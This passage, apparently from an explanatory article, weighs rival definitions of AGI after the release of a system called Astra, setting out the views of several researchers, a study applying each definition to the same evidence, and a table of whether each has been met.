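Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the announcements came several years late. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had trained them to do. The science writer George Musser interviewed him and several critics after Astra's release. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models could do many kinds of tasks, but poorly.

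He argues that predicting text is a special task because it requires knowledge of almost everything people write about, so a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. People's abilities don't depend on language in this way, since they can lose it through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. He replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning as cleanly.

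This is close to DeepMind's scale, on which those models were already "Emerging AGI". But being able to attempt any request is a very low standard of generality. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks test, although it would have given some answer to most written questions.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. He expects such a system to read far less than a person and learn much better. This is Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency. Someone who holds it could accept all of Astra's scores without agreeing that AGI has arrived.

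Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Being limited to what he can do does not count against its being human-level AI, because a system only has to match people. A lack of creativity might, but Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list because experts disagree about how to define and measure it.

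### Facts and words

If two people would still disagree about whether a system is AGI after seeing the result of every test they could think of, they disagree about what "AGI" means. This is probably true of Agüera y Arcas and Bach, since neither disputes how the models were trained or what they can do. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, instead made a claim that can be tested by giving Astra and eight-year-olds the same tasks. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

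Aguilera Briones tested how much the definition of AGI matters by applying several definitions to the same evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim being tested was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score or Chollet's definition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and was the only judge, so another researcher might sort some of them differently.

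The evidence from late 2026 still gives different answers.

| Definition | Has it been met? |
|---|---|
| A system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, since the first large language models |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown. In Epoch AI's trial on its own work, no model met the standard for an employee |
| Competent at most cognitive tasks (DeepMind's levels) | Plausible for tasks that a program can mark, but nobody has tested a representative range |
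| Full marks on all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown. GPT-5, the newer of the two models in the paper, got 57% |
| At or above the human median on ten faculties (DeepMind's framework) | Unknown, because half the faculties lacked good tests in March |

Most of these gaps are factual and could be filled by more testing, but testing could not settle which definition to use. Aguilera Briones argues that a public body choosing one for a law or a contract should also ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who checks the evidence and who may change the threshold later. Brockman's and Huang's announcements fail by that standard, regardless of what Astra can do, because neither of them named a threshold to check.
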